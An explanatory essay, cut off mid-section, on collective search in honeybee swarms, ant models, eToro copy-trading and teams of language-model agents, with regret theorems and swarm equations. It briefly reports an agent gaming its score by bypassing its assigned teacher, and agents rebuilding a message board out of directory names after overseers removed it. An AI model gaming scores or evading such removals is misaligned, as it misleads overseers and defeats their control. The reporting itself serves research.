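# Emergent collective optimisation in multi-agent AI systems, and whether it can be predicted or controlled

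## What collective optimisation is and what prediction and control mean

Collective optimisation is a search in which a group finds a good solution although no member compares all the possible ones. Each member tries a few possibilities, shares what it finds and joins whatever looks promising. Biologists have studied the process in honeybees since the 1950s, and computer scientists have designed algorithms based on the behaviour of ants. Groups of AI programs now search this way too, sometimes without their developers intending it. An *agent* is anything in such a group that senses, chooses and acts, such as an insect, a robot or an AI program. An *option* is an alternative the group may settle on, such as a nest site, a route or a plan.

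In late spring or early summer a strong honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm, of up to 10,000 bees, hangs in a cluster from a branch while several hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. The scouts find a dozen or more candidate sites, according to Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino (American Scientist, 2006), but most scouts know very few of them. Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, labelled every bee in three swarms and filmed the dances with which scouts advertise sites. Between 76 and 86 per cent of the dancers advertised only one site, and another 11 to 22 per cent advertised two. No supervising bee collected the reports, yet in each swarm the dancers came to advertise a single site. That site was never the first that scouts had reported. It was the ninth of 13 in one swarm, the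 second of 5 in another and the seventh of 11 in the last.

A swarm's choice of nest site is a search, unlike a vote on a list of candidates, because the number of sites, their quality and the order in which scouts will find them are all unknown at the outset. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which is nearly treeless and so has few natural nest sites. They offered each swarm five boxes, one with a roomy 40 litres and four with a cramped but acceptable 15. Swarms chose the large box in four trials out of five, once after scouts had found a small box nearly four hours earlier. Five trials are few, but swarms choosing at random would do this well less than one time in a hundred.

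Such a result raises three separate questions: whether the group agreed, whether it agreed on the best option by its own measure, and whether that measure is what people wanted. The swarm in the fifth trial failed on the second. The third matters to beekeepers, who have long captured swarms and put them into manufactured hives. A beekeeper with an empty hive gains nothing when the swarm finds an excellent nest site in a tree a kilometre away.

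### Three ways to search

A single planner could compare all the evidence and pick the best option, but it would need the time, memory and access to inspect every option. Many agents could instead search independently, and somebody could take the best result at the end. This covers more options, but the agents repeat one another's work and never build on one another's finds. The bees share their finds while they are still searching and reinforce the promising ones. A group that does this can develop a good find quickly, but everyone may commit to a mediocre option before anybody has found a better one.

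Developers face the same choice when they set up teams of *language-model agents*, AI programs in which a large language model decides the next action and can use tools. Sharing a search among agents helps only when they can search different parts in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of single agents and teams on six benchmarks, holding tools, prompts and computing budget fixed. Teams with a central coordinator beat a single agent by 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts. Teams whose agents exchanged messages as peers gained 9.2 per cent on web browsing, where there are many places to look. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

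*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent, four agents working independently, and a team of four that could see one another's solutions and scores. Each setup had the same model and the same budget. The team also wiped its memory three times, each time restarting from its best solution so far. The table gives the average final result over three runs.

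| Task | One agent | Four independent agents | Team that shares and forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (score in thousands, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Speeding up a low-level program (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Algorithmic puzzle (score, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

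The team won on every task, but sharing does not explain its whole lead. Before its first wipe, the team was already 13 per cent ahead of the independent agents on the puzzle, though slightly behind them on the programming contest.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a less clear-cut comparison, between 45 agents that shared a forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws and independent agents that were each assigned a section of code. The sharing group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. However, the group used about four times as much computation, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, the two approaches used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the independent agents caught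 some that the group missed.

### What a shared search needs

A shared search needs variation among its agents, a signal of quality, a way to draw agents to good solutions, a way to abandon old ones, and a rule for stopping.

Variation comes first because sharing adds little when every agent starts from the same idea. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude worked on a machine learning problem with a shared forum, a store for code and a server that scored their ideas. Each copy began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. When the researchers left the suggestions out, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The *exploration rate* is the share of choices that agents make independently of what others chose. A high exploration rate may not produce much variety when the agents are copies of one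 model. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

The *quality signal* is the noisy evidence an agent gets about how good an option is. A scout gets it by walking around the inside of a cavity. A language-model agent often gets it as a score from a test program, which may measure performance on the test exactly but be a poor guide to anything else.

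*Recruitment* occurs when an agent committed to an option brings others to it, by signal, example or request. It creates *positive feedback*, in which an option gains agents faster the more it already has. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 language-model workers spend nearly 12 days trying to set a language model's weights without training it. The workers had no planner or assigned tasks, but they published their results to a shared repository and read what was already there. Of the 232 results that set a new record, 194 drew follow-on work from another participant within six hours. Most of the effort soon went into one lineage, while side branches stayed short. Sharing makes the agents more alike, as well as their ideas. In a small test with two workers, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) found that a shared memory sped up the search and narrowed the gap between them, which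 helps the weaker worker but leaves the pair with less variety.

Positive feedback therefore needs a limit. Scout bees lose interest in a site after a while, and they also use *cross-inhibition*, in which supporters of one option make supporters of a rival option drop it. Wiping the memory of language-model agents has a similar effect. Tan and colleagues took a team that had stalled on the programming contest and gave it 30 more attempts per agent. The team improved by 1.4 per cent with its memory intact, and by 9.2 per cent when its memory was wiped and it restarted from its best solution. Restarting cost about three-fifths as much, though the gain varied a good deal over the three repeats. The reason may be that the agents made smaller edits as their sessions grew longer, with the typical change shrinking from about 150 lines of code to 30.

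A group also needs a way to tell when it has finished. Many animal groups use a *quorum*, the number of supporters at which the group treats its decision as made. Bees begin to prepare for flight when about 15 scouts are in view at one site, even if others are still dancing for another site. The workers in *Agora* had no such rule. The last record before Zhang and colleagues' data cutoff improved the score by 0.0000003 bits per byte, far less than the difference in score between two types of chip, and the workers kept posting after it.

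### What "emergent" means

A result is emergent when interaction among the members of a group produces it and no member has it as a rule or plan. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) uses the word for results that follow from how agents are connected, what each contributes and how information moves among them.

House-hunting ants show how a group can optimise without any member comparing the options. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models ants that don't remember earlier nests or compare one nest with another. Each ant inspects a nest and accepts it if it seems good enough, or walks on. With the model's settings, which are arbitrary, an ant accepts a good nest on 76 per cent of visits and a poor one on 24 per cent. If each visit is equally likely to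 be to either nest, an ant eventually commits to the good one with probability 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.24) = 0.76. Among 21 such ants deciding independently, a majority choose the good nest more than 99 times in 100. The comparison between the nests exists only in the number of ants that choose each one. The full model reproduced the main patterns of three sets of experiments with real colonies.

Emergence can also cover more than a choice among options. The taxonomy of risks in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes "emergent agency", meaning goals or capabilities that arise when harmless parts combine.

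### The channels that language-model agents share

For language-model agents, a channel is anything that one agent can write to and another can read. Forums are the most obvious kind, but code repositories also count. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work on one shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

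A developer may also open a channel between agents without meaning to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents had access to the same scratch store, and two of them held complementary halves of a computation. Nobody told the agents that the store was shared or asked them to collaborate. With some models, the agents found and used one another's partial results anyway. With one model, they coordinated in 50 out of 50 runs when given an everyday instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 out of 50 without it. Predicting whether a set of agents will act as a group therefore requires looking at such details as well as at the agents.

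### What there is to predict

Predicting a collective search can mean predicting whether the group will agree, how fast, on which option, or whether it will come up with options that nobody had listed. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, someone could reasonably have expected 30 copies of one model to choose similar names for their code, but it would have been very hard to predict the name itself.

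*Regret* is the average reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so it measures the quality of a search even when the group never agrees. A *mean-field model* is a set of equations for the share of agents in each state, such as undecided or committed to site A. It is exact only for a very large, well-mixed population, in which any agent may meet any other. A *metastable state* is one that the group would not choose from a balanced start but stays in for a long time once there. A *tipping point* is the level of outside influence at which a population switches abruptly to another state. Where a group has metastable states or tipping points, a forecaster needs to know its history and how close it is to a tipping point. The same difficulty arises with honeybees. Visscher (2003), in *How self-organization evolves*, points out that small shifts in the parameters of a self-organised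 system can produce large changes in outcome.

It may be easier to predict which way of organising agents will work best than how well the agents will perform. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their 260 configurations. The model correctly predicted the best way of organising the agents in 87 per cent of held-out cases, but accounted for only about 37 per cent of the variation in how well the agents performed.

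New options are harder still to predict. Nobody could have listed the winning method in *Agora* in advance, the way an experimenter can list five nest boxes. It descended from a chain of 145 contributions by 15 accounts. *AI: the swarm is here*, an August 2026 post by the multi-agent researcher baronca, adds questions about whether a group's agents may become able to preserve discoveries from one run to the next, divide up work without a planner, or get round a constraint that stops any one of them.

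### What there is to control, and what misalignment adds

Control can likewise mean choosing the goal, steering the search or stopping it. People choose the goal of an artificial group mostly by choosing its quality signal. They steer by changing what the agents see, which agents are connected, or what rules the agents follow. Zhang and colleagues steered their group midway through the run, when more than a third of all activity had gathered around one cluster of similar ideas. They added displays of neglected branches and told eight of the workers to favour those branches if the crowding continued. Within three hours a worker had set a new record by editing a part of the model that the others had largely ignored. There was no comparison group, and the displays and the instruction came too close together to tell which mattered. Too much steering can also slow a group down. When Anthropic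 prescribed a fixed workflow to its nine copies of Claude, their progress suffered badly.

Stopping a group is a separate problem from stopping a single agent. An agent is *corrigible* if it is willing to wait for human approval and to be corrected or switched off. But a group can carry on after losing a member or a communication channel. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI removed a message board that its agents had improvised, and the agents built another out of directory names.

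A *misaligned agent* is an AI agent that pursues something its developers or users did not want. A *stubborn agent* always supports the same option, whatever others do. It may be misaligned, mistaken or built that way, and people can also plant one to steer a group. Misalignment does not make a shared search less efficient. Recruitment spreads a trick for raising the score just as fast as it spreads a real improvement, and a group that searches well will find such tricks sooner.

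Anthropic's nine copies of Claude came close to this. Their task was to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and the score ran from 0, no better than the teacher, to 1, the best the strong model could do. The copies reached 0.97 after five days, whereas two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven. One copy noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to give that answer. Anthropic's researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Even the best legitimate method brought no statistically significant gain when they tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. They tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so the result is weak evidence about the others. It does show that a group can greatly improve its score on its own measure without delivering what people wanted.

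*Collective misalignment* can mean that a group's outcome conflicts with what people wanted, or with what its members would each prefer on their own. Either can occur without the other. If every agent prefers to game the score and the group does so, the outcome matches the agents' preferences but not what people wanted. If the agents would each choose one name for a file but converge on another as a group, the outcome departs from their individual preferences but may not matter to anyone.

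## How a group learns by copying choices and testing them

A group can learn with much less communication than scout bees' dances or language-model agents' forum posts provide. *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups* (Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi, 2017) analyses a model in which each agent sees only what one other agent last chose, tests that option once and keeps no record of the result. The model is simple enough to show how copying can turn many unreliable tests into a good collective choice, and how large a group must be for the paper's proof of this to hold.

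### The sample-and-adopt model

N agents choose among m options in a series of rounds. Each option has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it gives a good signal in any one round. The agents do not know these qualities. In every round, each agent takes two steps:

1. **Sample.** With probability 1 − μ, the agent looks at what a random other agent adopted in the previous round. With probability μ, the exploration rate, it picks one of the m options at random instead.
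2. **Adopt.** The agent looks at the latest signal from that option. It adopts the option with probability β if the signal is good and 1 − β if it is bad, where β is more than one half. Otherwise it sits out the round, and nobody can copy it in the next one.

All agents that test the same option in the same round see the same signal, just as investors who check the same fund all see whether it made money yesterday. An agent recruits others only by making a choice that they can see. Unlike scout bees, the agents in this model don't use cross-inhibition, so an option becomes less popular only when fewer agents adopt it.

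### How popularity stores the evidence

In a very large group, the luck of who copies whom averages out. If an option had a share P of the adopters in the last round, a fraction (1 − μ)P + μ/m of the agents sample it in this one. Of those, a fraction β adopt it after a good signal and 1 − β after a bad one. Its new share is therefore proportional to

[(1 − μ)P + μ/m] × (β after a good signal, or 1 − β after a bad one).

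Dividing by the total for all the options makes the shares add up to one. This is a mean-field model, although the shares still depend on random signals. Researchers also use mean-field models for populations of language-model agents.

Celis and colleagues recognised this equation as a version of the *multiplicative weights method*, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options. A single decision-maker using that algorithm keeps a number, or weight, for each option. After each round it multiplies the weight by a larger factor if the option did well and a smaller one if it did badly, and it then chooses options in proportion to their weights. In the group, no agent keeps any weights, because the number of adopters does the same job. If μ is zero and all options start equally popular, an option's share after any number of rounds is proportional to

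(β / (1 − β)) raised to the number of good signals it has given so far.

An agent that copies a random adopter therefore benefits from every signal since the start, although it looks at only one itself. An agent with limited memory could not achieve this much alone. *Collaboratively Learning the Best Option on Graphs, Using Bounded Local Memory* (Su, Zubeldia and Lynch, 2018) cites a 1970 proof that such an agent can never learn to choose only the best option.

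Suppose there are two options, one giving good signals 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Let β be 0.7, let the group start evenly divided, and ignore μ. The table shows the effect one round can have.

| Signals in the round | How often | Better option's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better option's is good | 40% | 70% |
| Both are good | 40% | 50% |
| Both are bad | 10% | 50% |
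| Only the worse option's is good | 10% | 30% |

The process is easiest to follow over several rounds using the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the better option's share to the worse one's. The log-odds rise by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, when only the better option gives a good signal, and fall by the same amount when only the worse one does. These cases have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, so the average change is (0.4 − 0.1) × 0.85, or about 0.25 a round. A 90 per cent share means odds of nine to one, or log-odds of 2.2, which the better option typically reaches in about nine rounds.

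An unlucky group will take longer. After nine rounds, more than 90 per cent of the group chooses the better option in a little over half of all runs, but the worse option is ahead in about one run in twenty. Adding agents would not change this, because they would all see the same unlucky signals. A higher β makes the group learn faster but also makes it easier to mislead. If β were 0.9, a single round in which only one option gave a good signal would raise that option's share of the group from half to 90 per cent, and in one such round in five it would be the worse option.

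### Why copying and testing need each other

Suppose agents copy but ignore the signals, adopting any option they sample with the same probability. Each option's share of the group then stays constant on average, but in a finite group it drifts at random. Without exploration, one option eventually takes over, and each option's chance of doing so equals its starting share. If two options start with equal shares, the worse one takes over half the time, so the group's full agreement is not evidence of the option's quality.

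When μ equals 1, agents test options but never copy each other. Every agent starts each round with a random option, so earlier signals don't affect later choices. In the example, the better option would have 56 per cent of the adopters on average in every round.

A small μ protects the group against losing an option altogether. Agents can't copy an option that nobody adopted in the last round. In the example, if the worse option has by luck given three more good signals than the better one, only about 7 per cent of adopters still choose the better option. In a group of 20, that is one agent or perhaps two. With μ at zero, if they sit out the next round and nobody copies them, the group loses the better option for good. With μ at 5 per cent, there is about a 40 per cent chance in each round that at least one of the 20 agents will try it again at random.

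Exploration also helps when the best option changes. Computer scientists add the same step to multiplicative weights and call the result *fixed share*. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) gives the step in exactly the form of the μ step above. It keeps every option at a minimum weight from which it can recover. Without it, according to *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026), the algorithm competes only with the best single option over the whole period. In the two-option example, an option with a one-in-a-million share would need 17 more good signals than its rival from then on to draw level, while an option with a 2.5 per cent share would need five more.

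Exploration means that some agents are always trying bad options. Su and colleagues point out that, in the 2017 model, the share of agents on wrong options never falls to zero as long as μ is above zero. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes how agents that care only about their own results prefer to use what others have already found rather than explore, so the group may settle on a worse option and stop exploring.

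### What the regret theorem guarantees

Celis and colleagues measure the group's performance by its regret, counting a good signal as a reward of 1 and a bad one as 0. The bound depends on δ = ln(β/(1 − β)), the amount by which a good signal for only one of two options moves the log-odds. For an infinitely large group and T rounds, they prove that

regret ≤ (ln m)/(δT) + δ + 6μ/δ.

The term (ln m)/(δT) accounts for regret from starting without information, and it shrinks as the run goes on. The term δ accounts for regret from reacting strongly to noisy signals, and 6μ/δ for regret from exploration. If the run lasts at least (ln m)/δ² rounds and μ is at most δ²/6, each term is at most δ, so regret is at most 3δ. The proof also requires β to be at most about 0.73. For a finite group, the bound doubles to 6δ, and in the informal statement of the theorem N must be at least roughly m^(1/δ²).

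This result is remarkable for agents with almost no memory, but it guarantees very little for groups of realistic size. Regret can never exceed 1, so a bound of 6δ is informative only if δ is below 1/6, or β below about 0.54. With two options, the bound then requires a group of roughly 2³⁶ agents, or 69 billion. In the worked example, even a group that always chose the worse option would have a regret of only 0.3. For the bound to rule that out, δ would have to be below 0.05, and the group would need about 2⁴⁰⁰ agents, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With β at 0.7, as in the example, the bound is about 5, so it rules out nothing, even though a large group learns well.

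The formal version, Theorem 4.4, is even more demanding. No group can meet its printed condition on the number of agents, N, because N appears on both sides and cancels out. This looks like a misprint, since the derivation needs δ² where the theorem has a quantity that contains N. With that correction, the theorem requires more than 10⁴⁰⁰ agents when there are two options and δ is 1/6.

These numbers come from the method of proof. Celis and colleagues compare the finite group with an infinitely large one that receives the same signals, and allow for the gap between them to grow up to fivefold each round. After t rounds, the relative gap could be as large as 5ᵗ/√N. With two options and δ at 1/6, the bound applies only after 25 rounds, by which time 5ᵗ is about 3 × 10¹⁷. N would have to exceed the square of that number, about 10³⁵, for the comparison to be informative. For longer runs, they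 divide time into stretches and restart the comparison at the beginning of each, which works because exploration keeps every option in use.

The theorem shows that a finite group can come close to the best option by this mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee this for several hundred scout bees or a few dozen language-model agents. It also doesn't show that small groups fail, because the fivefold growth is a worst case that real groups may never approach.

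### Guarantees for smaller groups

Later proofs get much stronger results by changing the rule. Lazarsfeld and Alistarh (2023), in *Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning*, note that the 2017 bound needs a group exponentially large in the number of rounds. In their rule, each agent meets one random agent per round and switches to that agent's option with a probability proportional to the reward that option has just given. Otherwise it keeps its own option. They prove that, with high probability, total regret over all rounds stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds. The whole group also settles on the best option, within a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the group's size. Both results hold only for "sufficiently large" groups, and the theorems give no minimum size.

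The rule also has no exploration step, so an option that everyone has dropped cannot return even if it improves. When rewards may change over time, Lazarsfeld and Alistarh guarantee good performance only for a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the group's size. They also construct sequences of rewards on which the rule keeps losing in longer runs.

Su and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers groups of any size. Their agents wake up at random times, ask a neighbour for its preferred option and test that option for themselves. An agent switches if the test goes well and otherwise keeps its earlier preference. With two options, the number of agents that prefer the better one then rises or falls by one at a time, and the odds of a rise against a fall are the ratio of the two qualities. In the worked example that ratio is 80 to 50. The probability that the whole group ends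 up on the better option is at least

1 − (50/80) raised to the number of agents that prefer it at the start.

If half the agents start with the better option, this comes to about 90 per cent for a group of 10 and 99 per cent for a group of 20.

Such small groups can succeed mainly because each test is independent. One misleading signal affects one agent, whereas in the 2017 model it affects everyone who tests that option in the round. Groups of language-model agents may fall between these two cases. If they run their own noisy tests, their errors can average out, but a fault in a shared test program will mislead them all in the same way. All of these theorems also measure quality by the signal itself, so they offer no protection against tricks that raise the score.

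### Traders who copy one another

Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, looked for the sample-and-adopt pattern on eToro, an online trading platform. An eToro user can follow another trader, and the platform then copies that trader's deals with the user's money. The data covered nearly a year from July 2011, with 57,455 users and 3.6 million observations, one for each user on each active day. The researchers treated traders as the options and counted a day's signal as good if the trader's new deals would have made a profit by the end of the day.

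The model predicts that popularity and performance should multiply each other. A good day should bring many new followers to a trader who already has many, but few to a trader whom hardly anyone follows. Krafft and colleagues compared three regressions that predicted each trader's share of the day's new followers:

| What the regression used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Average return over 30 days | under 1% |
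| Popularity and the latest day's performance, added together | 27% |
| Popularity and the latest day's performance, with an interaction between them | 37% |

The pattern fits the model, although popularity seems to matter much more than performance. The main evidence that users tested what they copied is the improvement from 27 to 37 per cent. When Krafft and colleagues fitted the full model, the best of the ten values they tried for β was 0.51. At that value, a good day improves a trader's popularity by only about 4 per cent relative to someone who had a bad day. Giving one day's result so little weight makes some sense on this platform, since 95 per cent of traders made a profit on fewer than 51 per cent of days.

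Krafft and colleagues also explain how popularity acts as a *prior*, the probability that a careful reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. The group's update has the same form, because sampling by popularity supplies the prior and the adoption step multiplies it by the new evidence. The match is exact in an infinitely large group without exploration, if one option gives good signals with probability β and every other option does so half the time. An option's popularity then equals the probability that it is the best one, given all the signals so far. Choosing options with those probabilities is a nearly optimal strategy called Thompson sampling. In the worked example, the match would require β to be 0.8, so a group with β at 0.7 shifts its choices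 more slowly than the evidence warrants.

The real traders matched this ideal only loosely. A trader's popularity had a correlation of 0.03 with the calculated probability that the trader was among the best. Among traders with at least one follower, the correlation was 0.17, or 0.43 on a logarithmic scale. In simulations on the same data, the fitted β of 0.51 made the group learn more slowly than it could have. Other research on eToro suggests that users who followed others tended to do better than those who traded for themselves, but often still lost money.

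It is also hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from the users rather than the website. eToro let users sort traders by number of followers, which would make popular traders easier to find even if nobody was using popularity as evidence. Krafft and colleagues could not reconstruct which traders the site had featured. They also tested the model only on totals, so individual users may have been following different rules.

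### Copying in the laboratory

*Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that controlled what people saw. It arranged 600 participants in chains of ten generations, with 20 people in each. Participants classified imaginary gemstones after seeing an earlier participant's answers and four new test results. An answer's popularity correlated at 0.60 with all the evidence the chain had received, so some information accumulated. Popularity correlated more strongly with the latest evidence, at 0.88, which suggests that people relied more on their own tests than on what they could copy.

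Hardy and colleagues varied the size of the generations in a second experiment, in which 1,000 participants designed spaceships from good and bad parts. When each participant saw four test flights of an earlier design, popularity had a correlation of 0.43 with the total evidence in generations of 20 people and 0.29 in generations of five. With only one test flight, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.16. Popularity matched the evidence less closely in smaller groups, though there were only one or two chains in each condition. The sample-and-adopt model predicted people's choices better than simple copying in four of the five conditions. Simple copying predicted them better in the condition with the strongest evidence, where testing would have been most informative.

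### Language-model agents that can choose when to copy

Language-model agents follow a fixed rule for copying only if a developer gives them one. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had groups of ten agents choose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Before choosing, an agent could look at one other agent's last choice and its reward, but thinking about whom to copy used some of the computation the agent was allowed for that round. A simple algorithm earned significantly more when it could copy than when it worked alone. None of the three language models showed a clear advantage over solo agents that used the same amount of computation, and groups of GPT-OSS-20B earned about a fifth less in total when they could copy.

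In 93 per cent of comparable cases, the copied option a GPT-OSS-20B agent used was better than any it had found itself. But the groups soon settled on a few good options and stopped looking for better ones. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports another experiment, in which language-model agents copied more than people did, with little regard for payoff.

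Jha and colleagues then tried a remedy much like μ. They blocked copying on a random 15 per cent of turns and made the agent choose an option it had neither tried nor seen, if any remained. This widened the search, but copying still brought no reliable advantage over solo agents under the same rule. Agents using another model, Qwen3-14B, had been thinking for so long that they failed to choose in 19 per cent of rounds, so a separate remedy reserved half of each agent's budget for choosing. This prevented the missed turns, but again copying brought no reliable advantage. Exploration can keep good options available, but the agents must also weigh what they copy against what they find themselves. In the sample-and-adopt rule, β sets that balance in advance.

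These were fairly small models, and stronger ones may make better choices about copying. But fixed rules also did well in a more realistic task, in which Jha and colleagues had groups of five agents write, revise and copy instructions for themselves. When a simple program decided when to copy, the groups came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of agents searching alone. They also used 76 to 78 per cent fewer tokens while learning, partly because they didn't have to test copied instructions again. Choosing at random whether and whom to copy worked about as well as a rule that adapted to each agent's past results.

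## Recruitment, dropping out and mutual inhibition in honeybee swarms

Scout bees influence one another more directly than the agents in the sample-and-adopt model do. They advertise good sites more strongly than poor ones, lose interest after a few trips, and interrupt bees that advertise rival sites. These habits help a swarm settle on one of two equally good sites and put off the choice when both are poor.

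### From one scout's find to take-off

Scouts report sites with the *waggle dance*. A bee runs forward while shaking her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The direction and length of the run indicate where the site is. Foragers use the same dance to advertise flowers. Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* how the zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed that bees dancing on a swarm carried no nectar or pollen, which suggested that they were advertising homes instead of food.

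In July 2007, biologists on Appledore Island tracked individual scout bees in seven trials with four swarms. In each trial, they offered the swarm a 40-litre box and a 15-litre box, marked the first few scouts to reach each box with paint, and filmed their dances. The larger box is a much better home, since colonies in hives of that size survived the winter with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.28 for the smaller size.

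In one trial, scouts found the two boxes six minutes apart. The bee that found the large box inspected it for about ten minutes, flew back and danced 162 circuits in six minutes. The bee that found the small box returned at about the same time and did not dance. When the first bee's dance ended, 23 bees were outside the large box and none were outside the small one, although the boxes stood only 40 metres apart.

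Most differences were less clear-cut. Over all seven trials, the marked scouts behaved as follows:

| | 40-litre box | 15-litre box |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts observed | 41 | 37 |
| Average length of first visit | 17.5 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| Share that danced | 80% | 49% |
| Average dance circuits per scout, over all trips | 89 | 29 |
| Standard deviation of circuits | 93 | 49 |

A single scout's dancing is therefore a very noisy signal of a site's quality, but a swarm doesn't need accurate scouts if several report on each site. When the biologists drew one scout at random from each box, the one from the large box had danced more in 81 per cent of 240 draws. When they added up the dances of six scouts from each box, the large box had the higher total in all 40 comparisons.

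A swarm is more likely to lose a good site at the beginning, when only one or two bees know about it. Discoverers seem to compensate for this by dancing more readily. Twelve of the 14 bees that first reached a box danced after that visit, compared with 35 of the 64 that came later. But in the one trial in which Seeley and Buhrman's swarms missed the best of five boxes, two scouts found that box and neither danced for it.

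### Dropping out

Scouts danced about 17 fewer circuits each time they returned to the swarm. *Moving without a purpose*, a study of how swarms find their way, points out that this steady decline favours good sites, because a scout that starts with a longer dance keeps dancing for more trips. If the decline were perfectly regular, a bee that began with 60 circuits would dance about 137 in all, roughly six times the total of about 23 for a bee that began with 20.

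A scout that has stopped dancing soon stops visiting the site. After first returning to the swarm without dancing, the marked bees made, on average, less than one more visit to their box. This turnover allows a swarm to change its choice of site. In a preliminary trial, Seeley and Buhrman waited until about nine bees were visible at a good box and one or two at a mediocre one. They then spoiled the good box by enlarging its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres. The number of bees there fell sharply, and within an hour the swarm took off towards the other box.

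### Stop signals and the quorum

Scouts also make one another drop out. A scout may give a dancing bee a *stop signal*, a butt of the head with a brief vibration at about 350 hertz. Several of the researchers behind the model described below helped study these signals in nine swarms. Dancers rarely stopped at once, but they gave up within 36 seconds of the first signal on average. The 525 stop signals recorded in 109 dances were concentrated near the end, even in long dances, which suggests that the signals ended the dances and did not simply become more common over time. However, the evidence is observational, as the team did not block the signals.

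To find out which scouts stop which dancers, the team gave two swarms a pair of identical boxes and marked visitors to one box pink and visitors to the other yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited the same one, a pattern called cross-inhibition. In two further swarms with only one box, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes.

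The decision to leave depends on a quorum at the site. Once scouts notice enough others there, they return to the cluster and begin *piping*, a sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. Biologists tested this by giving four swarms either one box or five identical boxes close together. With five boxes, the scouts spread out, so fewer met at any one entrance. Piping and take-off came much later, although the scouts were all visiting the same spot. Once piping has begun, scouts direct stop signals at dancers for every site, including their own. This ends recruitment and probably helps get all the scouts back to the cluster before it flies.

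### The equations for two sites

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, turned these steps into a mean-field model. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to two sites, and U the share committed to neither. Scouts move between these states at four rates:

- **Discovery (γ):** uncommitted scouts find a site on their own and commit to it.
- **Recruitment (ρ):** committed scouts bring uncommitted ones to their site.
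- **Abandonment (α):** committed scouts lose interest of their own accord.
- **Cross-inhibition (σ):** scouts committed to one site make supporters of the other uncommitted again.

The equations are

rate of change of A = γ_A U + ρ_A AU − α_A A − σAB

rate of change of B = γ_B U + ρ_B BU − α_B B − σAB

U = 1 − A − B.

Recruitment requires a supporter to meet an uncommitted scout, so it depends on the product of A and U, which produces the positive feedback. Cross-inhibition likewise requires supporters of different sites to meet. Pais and colleagues give each site a value v and set discovery and recruitment equal to v and abandonment equal to 1/v, so scouts join good sites faster and stay longer. They keep σ the same for all sites. These are convenient assumptions, not measured rates, so the numbers below illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how any real swarm behaves. Another assumption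 is that stop signals work on every scout, which would not hold for stubborn agents.

### How inhibition breaks a deadlock

Suppose both sites have the same value. A swarm gains nothing by comparing them further, but it still has to pick one, since it has only one queen and can't split up. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

rate of change of (A − B) = (A − B) × (vU − 1/v).

The cross-inhibition term cancels out because each group loses the same number of scouts to the other's stop signals. A small lead grows if U is more than 1/v² and shrinks if U is less. Stop signals therefore break a deadlock indirectly, by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, where the larger group then recruits more of them.

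The critical level of inhibition is the one at which an evenly divided swarm has exactly 1/v² of its scouts uncommitted. Pais and colleagues give it as

σ* = 4v³ / (v² − 1)².

For two sites of value 2, this is 4 × 8 / 3², or 3.56. For two sites of value 3, it is 4 × 27 / 8², or 1.69. A swarm with σ at 3 would thus be deadlocked over the poorer pair but not over the better one. Solving the equations at that level gives the following outcomes:

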